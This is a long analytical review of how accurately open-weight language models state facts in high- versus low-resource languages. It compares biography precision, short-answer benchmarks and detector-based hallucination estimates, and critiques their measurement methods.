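In the translated setup, scores varied more within the lower-resource groups. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, was 9.9 points in English, 13.4 in the high-resource group, 19.5 in the medium group and 23.4 in the low-resource group. One standard deviation above the low-resource average is 71.0%, close to the English average. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one low-resource biography in six was at least as precise as an average English one.

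The low-resource group's spread comes partly from combining six models that differ widely in these languages. A single model's scores also varied more with the wording of the prompt in this group. Across the three wordings, the standard deviation in the translated setup was 5.1 points in English, 6.6 in the high-resource group, 8.0 in the medium group and 10.2 in the low-resource group. Chataigner and colleagues conclude that models respond less consistently to different prompts in lower-resource languages.

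Shorter texts could explain much of this, because a score based on 34 facts varies more by chance than one based on 82. If each fact were right or wrong independently, with the group's average probability of being right, the standard deviation from chance alone would be about 5.0 points in English and 8.6 in the low-resource group. The observed values are only slightly higher. The three wordings also mean the same thing, so most of the variation probably comes from randomness in the model's output rather than from the wording.

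### Differences between families and sizes

The next table shows each model's results in the translated setup, again with the number of facts in brackets.

| Model | English | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 8B | 70.2% (75) | 68.3% (80) | 55.0% (58) | 28.4% (19) |
| Aya-23 35B | 75.1% (80) | 74.4% (80) | 63.2% (60) | 28.3% (21) |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 70.5% (82) | 63.7% (66) | 58.4% (65) | 54.3% (43) |
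| LLaMA-3 70B | 66.7% (92) | 68.6% (69) | 68.1% (68) | 67.4% (48) |
| Qwen2 7B | 73.0% (83) | 65.6% (70) | 52.8% (51) | 37.8% (32) |
| Qwen2 72B | 73.5% (86) | 74.7% (71) | 72.3% (52) | 57.4% (29) |

Chataigner and colleagues rate Qwen2 72B best overall. In the English-prompt setup, it had the highest average in every group, but it led by only 0.2 points both over Aya-23 35B in English and over LLaMA-3 70B in the low-resource group. In the translated setup, the best model was Aya-23 35B in English, Qwen2 72B in the high and medium groups, and LLaMA-3 70B in the low-resource group.

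Larger models were generally more precise than smaller ones from the same family, and size mattered most where the smaller model was weak. With English prompts, moving from Qwen2 7B to 72B added 1.9 points in English and 24.2 in the low-resource group. For Aya-23, the gains were 3.8 and 19.3 points. LLaMA-3 70B scored 7.6 points higher than the 8B version in the low-resource group but was slightly less precise in English. When the prompt was in the target language, the larger Aya-23 model was no more precise than the smaller one in the low-resource group.

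Official language support explains part of the pattern. Aya-23 supports all five high-resource languages and none of the low-resource ones, and its scores fell sharply in the low-resource group. But LLaMA-3 8B scored highest of the three small models in the medium-resource group, even though LLaMA-3 supports only two of the eight languages there, compared with six for Aya-23 and seven for Qwen2. It was also well ahead in the low-resource group, where it supports no languages. Official support may be a poor predictor of LLaMA-3's performance because Meta trained the underlying model on many more languages than it officially supports.

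Comparing Hindi with Hungarian could help separate the effects of support and resource level, but Chataigner and colleagues give exact averages only for groups, and both languages are in the medium group. They report that the Qwen2 models scored highest in Chinese, which they credit to a tokenizer (the program that splits text into word pieces) designed for Chinese characters. Qwen2 probably also had more Chinese training text, so the tokenizer may not be the main reason.

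The penalty for short texts may exaggerate Aya-23's sharp drop. Its low-resource biographies averaged about 20 facts, so many probably had fewer than ten and lost most of their score. When Mistral checked the same biographies against the native Wikipedias, it extracted about 36 facts per biography, and Aya-23 8B scored 41.7%, compared with 28.4% after translation. Checking against a native Wikipedia usually lowers scores, so this increase suggests that the penalty or the translation step lowered the translated score. Qwen2 7B's score also rose, but by less.

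LLaMA-3 70B had an almost constant error rate, but it wrote much less in the low-resource languages. By the same rough multiplication, its biographies contained about 61 supported facts in English and 32 in the low-resource group. Shorter texts tend to be a few points more precise, so a small gap might appear if the texts were equally long. The result also depends on the reference, since the same model scored 67.1% in English and 49.8% in the low-resource group when checked against the native Wikipedias.

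### Answers in the wrong language

The scores cover only usable answers. Chataigner and colleagues ran a language identification program on every answer and discarded those in the wrong language. The minimum of 20 distinct words also removed texts that repeated the same words endlessly. This table shows the share of answers that they kept:

| Model | Prompt in English | Prompt in the target language |
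|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 8B | 70.8% | 80.4% |
| Aya-23 35B | 84.5% | 83.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 83.7% | 88.5% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 81.6% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 89.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 74.5% | 89.4% |

Prompting in English produced more unusable answers from four of the six models. The difference was largest for Qwen2 72B, with a quarter of its answers unusable. Its narrow lead in the English-prompt setup is based on scores that leave out these failures. Larger models were not always better at staying in the requested language.

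The LLaMA-3 models needed a different prompt. When Chataigner and colleagues asked for a biography in the target language, the models often replied in English, and only 22% of the answers were usable. Adding an instruction such as "en Français" at the end of the French prompt raised the share to 88%. The other models did not get this instruction, so the translated and native-reference setups do not compare the model families on entirely equal terms. Even with the instruction, LLaMA-3 often failed in Japanese, Chinese and Korean. Many of its rejected answers used the Latin alphabet instead of the language's own script.

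The models rarely answered in Malay or Javanese, so the low-resource averages mostly describe Bengali, Tamil and Swahili. The amount of missing data also differs between models. Each language makes up about 5.3% of the prompts. The filter removed 10% to 11% of the Qwen2 models' answers to prompts in the target language. That is about the share of two languages, which would fit an almost complete failure in Malay and Javanese. The filter removed only 5% of LLaMA-3 70B's answers, so at least half of its Malay and Javanese answers must have passed. LLaMA-3 70B's low-resource average may therefore cover languages that are largely missing from Qwen2's.

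This filtering can make a model look better than it is. Someone who asks for a biography in Javanese and gets one in English may not be able to read it, but the answer does not lower the model's score. If all of Qwen2 72B's unusable answers were for Malay and Javanese, counting them as zero would cut its low-resource score in the translated setup from 57.4% to roughly 34%. That is harsh, because an answer in the wrong language can still be accurate. Some rejected answers may also have been in the right language, since Malay and Indonesian are similar enough for a language identification program to confuse them.

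### Long-form results for other models

A later long-form test also found lower scores in Chinese than in English, the only two languages it covered. Braslavski and colleagues had LLaMA-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the successor to Qwen2 7B, write about rivers, natural disasters and car models. The table shows the answers' precision when the evaluator model used only the main Wikipedia page in the same language.

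| Topic | LLaMA-3 8B, English | LLaMA-3 8B, Chinese | Qwen2.5 7B, English | Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 31% | 21% | 34% | 25% |
| Disasters | 46% | 30% | 46% | 29% |
| Cars | 38% | 26% | 40% | 30% |

LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 both scored between 9 and 17 points lower in Chinese, even though the Chinese test left out subjects without a Chinese Wikipedia page, which tend to be more obscure. Qwen2.5 comes from a Chinese company, but its gap was not clearly smaller than LLaMA-3's.

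Much of this gap could come from the measurement. The test checked Chinese, a high-resource language, against native references. In the biographies, native references also produced a gap of about 12 points for the high-resource group, which fell to 2.5 points with English Wikipedia. The Chinese evaluator model was also too strict when checked against human labels, and its scores were about eight points too low. GPT-5, a closed model included for comparison, had an even larger gap of 17 to 26 points. A larger gap would be expected if the checking process rejects many true statements in Chinese, because a more accurate model makes more true statements that can be wrongly rejected.

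The subject's popularity affected precision more than the language did. In English, LLaMA-3's precision fell from 58% for the most popular rivers to 25% for the least popular ones. Its precision for popular rivers in Chinese was 39%, higher than for obscure rivers in English.

The long-form evidence is not entirely consistent, since *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* found no link between a language's resources and its hallucination rate.

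### Short-answer tests from 2025 and 2026

Short-answer tests cover newer models and a wider range of languages. They are weaker evidence about factual errors in biographies because each question requires a specific fact, while a model writing a biography can leave out facts it would get wrong.

Most of these tests find more errors in low-resource languages. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports higher error rates in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Swahili and Turkish were exceptions, with error rates similar to those of medium-resource languages. LLaMA-3 70B was the most accurate model. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) also reports that accuracy dropped consistently in low-resource languages, although programs for detecting the errors worked about as well there as in other languages.

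#### Indian languages

Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues (2025), in *BHRAM-IL*, tested 14 open-weight models in English, Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia. Their 10,265 questions covered facts as well as mathematics, reasoning and word order. The models scored best in English and, among the Indian languages, best overall in Hindi. Scores in Odia fell the most when the instructions were in the same language as the question. Mistral-NeMo 12B had one of the steepest drops, from 0.58 out of 1 in English to between 0.26 and 0.33 in the Indian languages.

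Answers in the wrong language were common here too. The table shows how often this happened when the instructions were in English, and how a more lenient score changed the results. The strict score mainly requires an exact match with the expected answer. The lenient one accepts small spelling differences and compares an answer in the wrong language with the correct answer in that language.

| Model | Wrong language | Strict score | Lenient score |
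|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 24.5% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.1% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.0% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.9% | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Many answers that failed the strict test therefore contained the right information in the wrong language or with a different spelling. The two changes were made together, so the scores do not show how much each contributed. The wrong-language rates also include true-or-false questions, where more than half of the answers were in the wrong language. Replying "True" in English to a Hindi question is a much less serious failure than writing a whole biography in English.

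When the instructions were in the same language as the question, Qwen3 answered in the wrong language less often (21.9%), but its lenient score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.56. LLaMA-3.2 showed the same pattern. Terdalkar and colleagues translated most of the questions by machine, and bilingual reviewers checked only about a tenth of them, so poor translations may account for some of the gap between English and the Indian languages.

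The more recent *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gap can be small. It tested models on 3,471 questions about India in each of ten languages. Gemma 4 31B answered 62.2% correctly in English, 66.9% in Hindi, 60.7% in Marathi and 58.1% in Gujarati. Special training on a language does not guarantee a small gap, however. Sarvam 30B, which its developers trained specifically on Indian languages, answered 48.7% correctly in English, 38.6% in Hindi and 33.2% in Tamil.

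Gemma 4's published scores in the other six languages are less reliable. In Assamese, for example, it supposedly answered 70.1% of 153 commercial studies questions correctly, but that would be 107.25 questions, which is not a whole number. Its scores in these six languages also differ by almost the same amount in every subject, which would be very unusual in real test results. The scores may be estimates, or Jain and colleagues may have processed them in a way they do not describe. The judge was Gemma 3 12B, from the same family as Gemma 4, and nobody compared its verdicts with human ones.

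#### Burmese and Armenian

Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, tested LLaMA models on 99 Burmese questions about mpox and a 70B LLaMA model on 50 Armenian questions about general topics. Neither test had an English version, so the results cannot show whether the models made more errors than they would have in English.

The reported hallucination rates in Burmese were low. LLaMA-3.1 8B's rate was 19.2% without examples in the prompt and 6.2% with three examples and step-by-step reasoning. But an answer counted as a hallucination only if another language model judged that it contradicted the reference answer, and vague answers usually contradict nothing. SeaLLM 1.5B, a small model for Southeast Asian languages, had one of the lowest rates at about 5%, yet 40% to 50% of its answers were very generic.

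Human checks of the Armenian answers showed that the automatic labels were unreliable. When LLaMA answered without a supporting paragraph, the program labelled 32% of its answers as hallucinations. Human reviewers judged 11 of the flagged answers to be correct. Among the 50 answers, they also found 20 false ones that the program had missed, so the actual error rate was at least 40%.

#### Answers based on a supplied text

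Models make some errors in low-resource languages even when they do not have to remember the fact. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave models a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to each question. A detector then marked any part of the response that the passage did not support. The marked parts are faithfulness errors, so they do not measure how much a model knows. The table shows the share of answers with at least one marked word or word piece. Deep Cogito built the two Cogito models on Qwen and LLaMA.

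| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B, based on Qwen | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B, based on LLaMA | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The detector marked far more answers in Icelandic than in English for every model, and the smallest model did worst in all four languages. Missing knowledge cannot be the main reason, because the passage contained the answer. But Thoresen and Smart warn that their detector may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages. They trained it on errors that GPT-5-mini inserted into correct answers, and chose its design after tests in Danish and German only. The Icelandic rates may therefore be too high, although false alarms would have to be very common to explain the whole gap with English.

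## Why did a study of 30 languages find no link between resources and hallucination rate?

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 11 small open-weight models on long answers in 30 languages and found no link between a language's resource level and the models' hallucination rate. Biographies, by contrast, were 24 points less precise in low-resource languages than in English. The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference between these results. The 30 languages don't include English, or the three languages that make up most of the low-resource biographies (Bengali, Tamil and Swahili). The questions also differed from language to language, and the program that detected the errors may not be accurate enough to compare languages.

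### Questions from each language's own Wikipedia

Islam and colleagues wanted to know how often models are wrong when people ask for information in their own language. They picked random articles from each language's Wikipedia and kept those with at least 2,000 characters and a history of collaborative editing. They left out articles with warning tags, such as the tag for missing references. GPT-4 then wrote up to two questions about the opening section of each article. This gave 51,133 questions from 25,685 articles. Most languages have between 1,500 and 2,000 questions, but Sindhi has 1,029 and Hindi only 367.

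The models had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters and came from six families: Aya-23, LLaMA-3, Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Mistral and EuroLLM, which was designed for European languages. They answered without being given the article.

### From marked tokens to a hallucination rate

The study's hallucination rate is the share of generated tokens (words or pieces of words) that are part of a false or unsupported passage. To find these tokens, Islam and colleagues trained a version of LLaMA-3 8B as a detector, which reads the opening section of the article and the answer, then marks each token as hallucinated or not. The training data came from FAVA, an English collection of about 30,000 texts with deliberately inserted errors, which they machine-translated into all 30 languages. Training in every language is sensible, because *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* found that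 detectors trained only on English did badly in other languages, although that test used short answers and a different type of detector.

A detector marks some correct tokens and misses some wrong ones. Its precision is the share of marked tokens that are wrong (which differs from the factual precision of a text), and its recall is the share of wrong tokens that it marks. Islam and colleagues built a test collection, mFAVA, to measure both. GPT-4 wrote short passages in each language in answer to 300 questions, then inserted errors of six types, including wrong names, invented facts and subjective remarks. GPT-4 labelled the errors as it inserted them, so the researchers could compare the detector's marks with these synthetic labels.

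The estimated rate corrects the number of marked tokens for both kinds of mistake:

estimated rate = (P × D) / (R × N)

D is the number of tokens the detector marks, N is the total number of tokens, P is the detector's precision and R is its recall. As an invented example, suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens in some language and the detector marks 800 of them, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75.

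1. Of the 800 marked tokens, 90% are really wrong, which is 720.
2. These 720 are only 75% of all the wrong tokens, so the total is 720/0.75 = 960.
3. The estimated hallucination rate is 960/10,000, or 9.6%.

Without the correction, the rate would have been 8%. If precision and recall are equal, they cancel out and the correction changes nothing.

### Rates by language and model

The models' average hallucination rates across all languages were between 7% and 12%, and the two Gemma models had the lowest. Sindhi had the lowest rate of any language, at 5.83%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%. High-resource languages were near both ends of the ranking. Chinese had the third-lowest rate and Japanese the second-highest.

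The hallucination rate did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or with the number of articles in its Wikipedia, but the study could have missed a weak link. With 30 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Noise in the estimates also makes a real correlation look weaker. For example, Aya-23 8B's rate in Chinese was 10.1% with a standard deviation of 7.4 points.

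Models wrote longer answers in high-resource languages, so those answers contained more wrong tokens in total. But the share of wrong tokens barely correlated with answer length (−0.05).

Models with up to 3 billion parameters had higher hallucination rates than those with 7 to 9 billion. This held for LLaMA and Qwen, but EuroLLM's two sizes did not clearly differ, and the larger Gemma model had a higher rate than the smaller one. The statistical test for these comparisons treated 15 estimates per model as independent, but they came from five sets of answers, each scored by three copies of the detector. The evidence is therefore weaker than the published p-values indicate.

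Islam and colleagues also report that model families with more officially supported languages hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88 and a p-value of 0.049. This correlation uses only five data points, one each for Aya, EuroLLM, Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen. With four points, it would have to be above 0.95 to reach the same level of significance, so leaving out one family could easily make it non-significant. The families also differ in training data and in the model sizes tested. For example, the LLaMA and Qwen averages include 3B models, while the only Aya model tested is 8B. The correlation is poor evidence that supporting more languages causes hallucinations.

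### Why the detector's precision may not hold on ordinary answers

The formula assumes that the detector is as precise on ordinary answers as it was on the test passages. But GPT-4 inserted about 42,000 errors into those passages across the 30 languages. That is between four and five errors per passage if every question produced a passage, and the original passages were only three to five sentences long. Errors are much rarer in ordinary answers, which leaves more correct tokens for the detector to mark by mistake. Its precision therefore falls, even if it is just as likely to mark any given correct or incorrect token.

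The effect can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a detector marks 75% of wrong tokens and 5% of correct ones.

| | Test passages | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokens per 1,000 | 400 | 80 |
| Wrong tokens that the detector marks | 300 | 60 |
| Correct tokens that it marks | 30 | 46 |
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.57 |

If researchers apply the precision of 0.91 from the test passages to the ordinary answers, the formula gives a rate of almost 13%, although the true rate is 8%.

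The detector may wrongly mark a larger share of correct tokens in some languages than in others. This could hide a link with resources, whereas an error of the same size in every language would not. If the share were 2% in one language and 8% in another, with everything else as in the example, the formula would give rates of about 10% and 15%, even though the true rate in both languages is 8%. That gap is almost half the difference between Sindhi and Hebrew.

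The estimate depends only on the ratio of precision to recall, so Islam and colleagues argue that the absolute values of the two matter little. But the ratio also changes when errors become rarer, because precision falls while recall can stay the same.

A standard alternative avoids this problem. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which replaces precision with specificity, the share of correct items that the detector leaves unmarked. If m is the share of tokens marked, R the recall and S the specificity, then

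true rate = (m + S − 1) / (R + S − 1)

In the example, m is 0.106 and S is 0.95, so the result is 0.056/0.70, or 8%. In simulations, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that this correction stayed unbiased when the true rate differed between the labelled and test data, unlike the other corrections it examined. Islam and colleagues report precision and recall but not specificity, although anyone could calculate it by running the detector on the study's labelled passages.

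False alarms matter most when errors are very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if only 0.1% of items belong to a category and a program wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the items it flags will be false alarms. Hallucinated tokens are much more common than that, so false alarms should distort the 30-language study less.

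Even the better formula works only if the detector recognises natural errors as reliably as inserted ones. That is doubtful, because people who labelled some of the test passages judged 47% of the errors they marked unlikely or very unlikely to fool a reader. If models' natural errors are more convincing, the detector probably misses more of them, and the true rates are higher than the corrected ones.

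The correction also strongly affects the most extreme result, the rate for Hebrew. The detector's recall in Hebrew was only 33%, so the formula multiplied the share of marked tokens by about 2.5. The factor was about 1.2 for Sindhi, about 1.6 for Cantonese, and between 0.99 and 1.26 for the other languages with published figures. The published rates imply that the detector marked roughly 6.7% of Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of Sindhi tokens, so the correction widened the gap between them from less than two points to 11. Hebrew may need a correction this large, but its top position depends on that correction, and Hebrew is the language in which the detector worked worst.

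The only three languages in the study with an Arabic-based script, Sindhi, Arabic and Urdu, are all among the four with the lowest hallucination rates. This could be a coincidence, or the detector could behave differently with that script.

Comparisons between models are also less reliable because Islam and colleagues measured precision and recall once per language, on text written by GPT-4, and applied the same values to all 11 models. In a biology exam test reported in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), applying one correction to both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B made the less accurate model look better, with high apparent confidence. The differences between model sizes and families in the 30-language study could contain similar errors.

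### The check against human labels

Islam and colleagues had people label errors in only five of the 30 languages: Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Against these labels, the detector's average precision in the five languages was 69%, compared with 90% against the synthetic labels. Its recall was 63%, compared with 80%.

They defend the synthetic labels mainly on the grounds that both sets of labels lead to similar estimates. They calculated the hallucination rates of LLaMA-3 8B, Aya-23 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in the five languages, once with each set. The 15 pairs of estimates had a correlation of 0.83.

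Much of this agreement is built in, because both estimates start from the same marked tokens. Changing the labels only multiplies all three models' rates in a language by the same number, so the models can never change order within a language. For comparing languages, the useful figures are the averages over the three models:

| Language | Rate with synthetic labels | Rate with human labels |
|---|---|---|
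| Arabic | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Chinese | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| German | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| Turkish | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 9.9% |

The correlation across these five pairs is about 0.68, which could easily be chance with so few languages. Russian had the highest rate with the synthetic labels, but Turkish had the highest with the human ones. Arabic had the lowest rate with both. German was more than three points above Chinese with the synthetic labels but almost equal to it with the human ones.

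The human labels were also not fully independent of GPT-4's. Annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4 in a screening test to take part. For the 50 passages per language that all five annotators labelled, Islam and colleagues used the labels of the annotator who agreed most with GPT-4. Both steps made the human labels more similar to GPT-4's.

None of the five languages is low-resource, so the check cannot show whether the estimates are reliable for Sindhi, Urdu or Basque. It also covered only GPT-4's passages. Nobody labelled errors in the 11 models' answers, so the detector was not tested on the text it was meant to judge.

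### Multi-FAct's ranking of nine languages

Resource level also did not predict the results when Shafayat and colleagues compared languages with their Multi-FAct pipeline. In every language, they asked models for biographies of the same people, the national leaders of 2015, and checked the answers against English Wikipedia. All the models in the table are closed, so the scores serve only as a comparison.

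| Language | Script | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Latin | 63.3% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| German | Latin | 62.7% | 57% | 66% | 60% |
| Swahili | Latin | 61.9% | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| English | Latin | 61.5% | 57% | 70% | 58% |
| French | Latin | 61.3% | 59% | 64% | 58% |
| Bengali | Bengali | 58.2% | 12% | 36% | 58% |
| Arabic | Arabic | 51.5% | 24% | 45% | 51% |
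| Korean | Korean | 48.7% | 18% | 45% | 52% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 48.7% | 40% | 43% | 53% |

GPT-4 scored 13 points higher in Swahili than in Chinese, although Chinese has about 500 times Swahili's share of Common Crawl. English ranked fourth in GPT-4's scores, slightly behind Swahili, although Shafayat and colleagues conclude that English has a consistent advantage in accuracy. GPT-4 produced more correct facts in English because it wrote more in English.

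Script predicts these scores better than resource level does. In seven of the eight models Shafayat and colleagues tested, every Latin-script language scored higher than every other language. In the eighth, GPT-4o, Bengali tied with English and French. One possible reason for the pattern is that many leaders' names look the same in Swahili and English but not in Chinese or Korean, so a model may fail to recognise the person. GPT-4's scores also varied much more from leader to leader in Chinese than in English (a standard deviation of 23 points versus 9), as one would expect if it confused some leaders with other people. But with only nine languages, the pattern may have other causes.

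Resource level predicted neither the 30-language study's results nor Multi-FAct's, but Multi-FAct offers little support for the study because the two rank languages differently. Chinese and Arabic had some of the lowest hallucination rates in the 30-language study but were among the three or four least accurate languages for GPT-4 in Multi-FAct. The studies tested different models, but their rankings should agree more closely if both reflected stable properties of the languages.

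### What could explain the disagreement with the biography study

The study by Chataigner and colleagues differs from the 30-language study in almost every part of its design.

| | 30-language study | Biography study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 models, 1.7B to 9B | 6 models, 7B to 72B |
| Languages | 30, without English | 19, including English |
| Task | Answers to questions | Biographies |
| Subjects | Different in each language | The same 485 people |
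| Reference | Article in the same language | English or same-language Wikipedia |
| Checking | Trained detector, with a correction | Mistral 7B, without a correction |
| Unit | Tokens | Atomic facts |
| Answers in the wrong language | No filter described | Removed |

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Small models had the largest gaps in the biographies, so a study of small models should have found a link more easily. Both studies tested Aya-23 8B and LLaMA-3 8B, which were less precise in the low-resource biographies.

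The selection of languages matters more. The studies share 12 languages, including all five from the biography study's high-resource group. Malay is the only one from its low-resource group, and the models rarely managed to write biographies in it. Most of the shared languages are therefore high- or medium-resource. When Chataigner and colleagues translated the answers, average precision in those two groups differed by only eight points, which a noisy detector could easily miss.

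Islam and colleagues included other languages with little text, such as Sindhi and Basque. But they needed GPT-4 to create the test passages, so they dropped languages that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote badly, including Amharic, Hausa and Tamil. If open-weight models struggle in the same languages, this removed many of the cases where errors were most likely.

The questions may also have been easier in some low-resource languages. A small Wikipedia probably has a larger share of articles about well-known subjects, and models make fewer errors about those. In the river test by Braslavski and colleagues, popularity affected precision more than language did, so easier questions could cancel out a language gap. But Sindhi Wikipedia may also have many articles about local people and places that rarely appear in English text, which would make its questions harder. Only a comparison of the subjects would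 show which effect is stronger.

The questions were drawn from the reference article, so the article contains the answer even when the Wikipedia is small. Islam and colleagues checked 50 questions in five languages and found that the article contained the answer for 98% of them. In the biographies, however, models could mention anything about a person, and the gap widened when the reference was a shorter Wikipedia in the same language. The 30-language study should therefore penalise low-resource languages less for missing coverage, which may make its results more accurate.

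Counting tokens instead of facts can change the result too. Suppose a sentence of 20 tokens contains four facts, and the only mistake is a year that takes up one token. The token-level rate is 5%, but 25% of the facts are wrong. A token-level rate also falls when a model adds general remarks that contain no facts, or says it does not know. Islam and colleagues read 60 of Aya-23's German and Arabic answers and found that 10% repeated words or sentences and 5% were "I don't know". If such answers are more common in low-resource languages, they could keep the rates there low. On the other hand, Thoresen and Smart, whose detector found more errors in lower-resource languages, warn that tokenizers split words in these languages into more pieces, which may inflate token-level rates.

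Answers in the wrong language could also hide a link. If a model correctly answers a Sindhi question in English, the answer lowers the Sindhi hallucination rate without showing that the model is accurate in Sindhi. The gap that Chataigner and colleagues measured concerns accuracy when a model writes in the requested language, so their filter cannot have created it by discarding accurate English answers.

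### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would give the same models two sets of questions, one about the same subjects in every language and one drawn from each language's own Wikipedia. The languages would need to include English, Bengali, Tamil, Swahili, Sindhi and Hebrew. Researchers would score every answer in the requested language both by token and by atomic fact. Native speakers would then check a random sample of each model's answers, using any source they could find, so that the corrections were based on natural errors.

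If the gap between high- and low-resource languages appeared only for the shared subjects, the difficulty of the questions would explain the disagreement. If it appeared only when researchers counted facts, the cause would be the unit of measurement. A gap in every condition would point to the original detector or the choice of languages.

An easier first step would be to run the detector on the existing biographies in the 12 shared languages. Since these texts already have factual precision scores, any difference in the ranking of languages would have to come from how the two studies measure errors, not from the subjects or the models.

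## Are models more accurate about local subjects in the local language?

It depends on the model. Strong closed models and a few open-weight ones answer questions about a country better in its own language than in English. Most open-weight models do better in English, even on questions from local exams, although English helps them less on those exams than on general questions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and short answers. The long-form tests mostly cover subjects that are famous everywhere.

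### Famous subjects in test sets

Chataigner and colleagues collected biographies of people who all have a page even in the Javanese Wikipedia, which had only about 73,000 pages at the time. Many of these people are American, and anyone with a page in such a small encyclopaedia is probably known around the world.

Facts about these people exist in every language in the test and are especially plentiful in English. The biographies therefore mainly test whether a model can express widely available knowledge in Bengali or Swahili. But there may be more text in Swahili than in English about a singer who is famous only in Tanzania, so the accuracy gap between the two languages could shrink or even reverse for people like her.

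Popularity also depends on the language. Braslavski and colleagues ranked their rivers, disasters and car models by English Wikipedia page views. The correlation with Chinese page views was about 0.6 for rivers and cars but only 0.16 for disasters, so a disaster that few English readers look up may be well known to Chinese readers. Braslavski and colleagues also left out very short articles, which contain too little to check an answer against. Any test that needs a reference article will therefore miss the most obscure subjects.

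### Long texts by region

Shafayat and colleagues compared biographies of national leaders by continent. The table shows the factual precision of GPT-4, a closed model, with the highest score for each language in bold.

| Language | Africa | America | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 62.4% | **64.1%** | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| German | 62.2% | **64.2%** | 61.6% | 62.8% |
| Swahili | **64.3%** | 63.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
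| English | 60.7% | **63.2%** | 61.3% | 60.7% |
| French | 59.5% | **65.5%** | 60.9% | 59.4% |
| Bengali | 57.9% | 57.4% | 58.5% | **58.9%** |
| Arabic | 49.3% | **55.9%** | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Korean | 48.1% | **50.1%** | 49.0% | 47.6% |
| Chinese | 45.3% | 50.2% | 47.9% | **51.4%** |

GPT-4 was most accurate about American leaders in six languages and about European leaders in two. Among the five languages from Africa and Asia, only in Swahili was it most accurate about leaders from the language's home continent, and its accuracy there was just 0.6 points higher than for American leaders.

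Most of these differences are small. With roughly 50 countries per continent, two continents could easily differ by two points in English through chance alone, and by almost five in Chinese, where scores varied more from leader to leader. The reference was English Wikipedia, which may cover African and Asian leaders less fully.

Continents are a crude measure of what is local. When Shafayat and colleagues compared smaller regions, GPT-4's Chinese biographies contained more correct facts for leaders from Eastern Asia than for leaders from any other region. This is consistent with a local advantage, but Eastern Asia has only a few countries.

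The regional scores from Braslavski and colleagues allow a similar check for open-weight models. If writing in Chinese helped with nearby subjects, precision should fall least for Asian subjects. The table shows how many points lower each model scored in Chinese than in English.

| Topic and model | Asia and Oceania | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, LLaMA-3 8B | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Rivers, Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 12 | 7 |
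| Disasters, LLaMA-3 8B | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| Disasters, Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 18 | 8 |
| Cars, LLaMA-3 8B | 9 | 16 | 9 |
| Cars, Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 13 | 8 |

The drop was always smaller for Asia and Oceania than for the Americas, but it was smaller than for Europe only in Qwen2.5's texts about rivers, and there by one point. This is weak evidence either way, because the Asian group includes Australia and the Chinese scores leave out subjects without a Chinese Wikipedia page, which were more common in some regions than in others.

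### Exam questions from 86 countries

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested local knowledge much more directly in *INCLUDE-2.0*. They collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school and university exams and from tests for professional certificates and local licences, such as driving licences. They used GPT-5.5, a closed model, to translate every question into English, so each model answered the same questions in both languages. Every question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

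GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four types:

| Type | Where the answer comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Knowledge that is the same everywhere | A law of physics |
| Region-conditional | Rules that differ between countries | The voting age |
| Region-anchored | Widely documented facts about a place | A major historical event |
| Region-embedded | Facts found mainly in local sources | A traditional instrument |

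The last three types make up the region-specific questions. GPT-5.5 chose the same type as a human annotator for about 80% of a sample of 100 questions.

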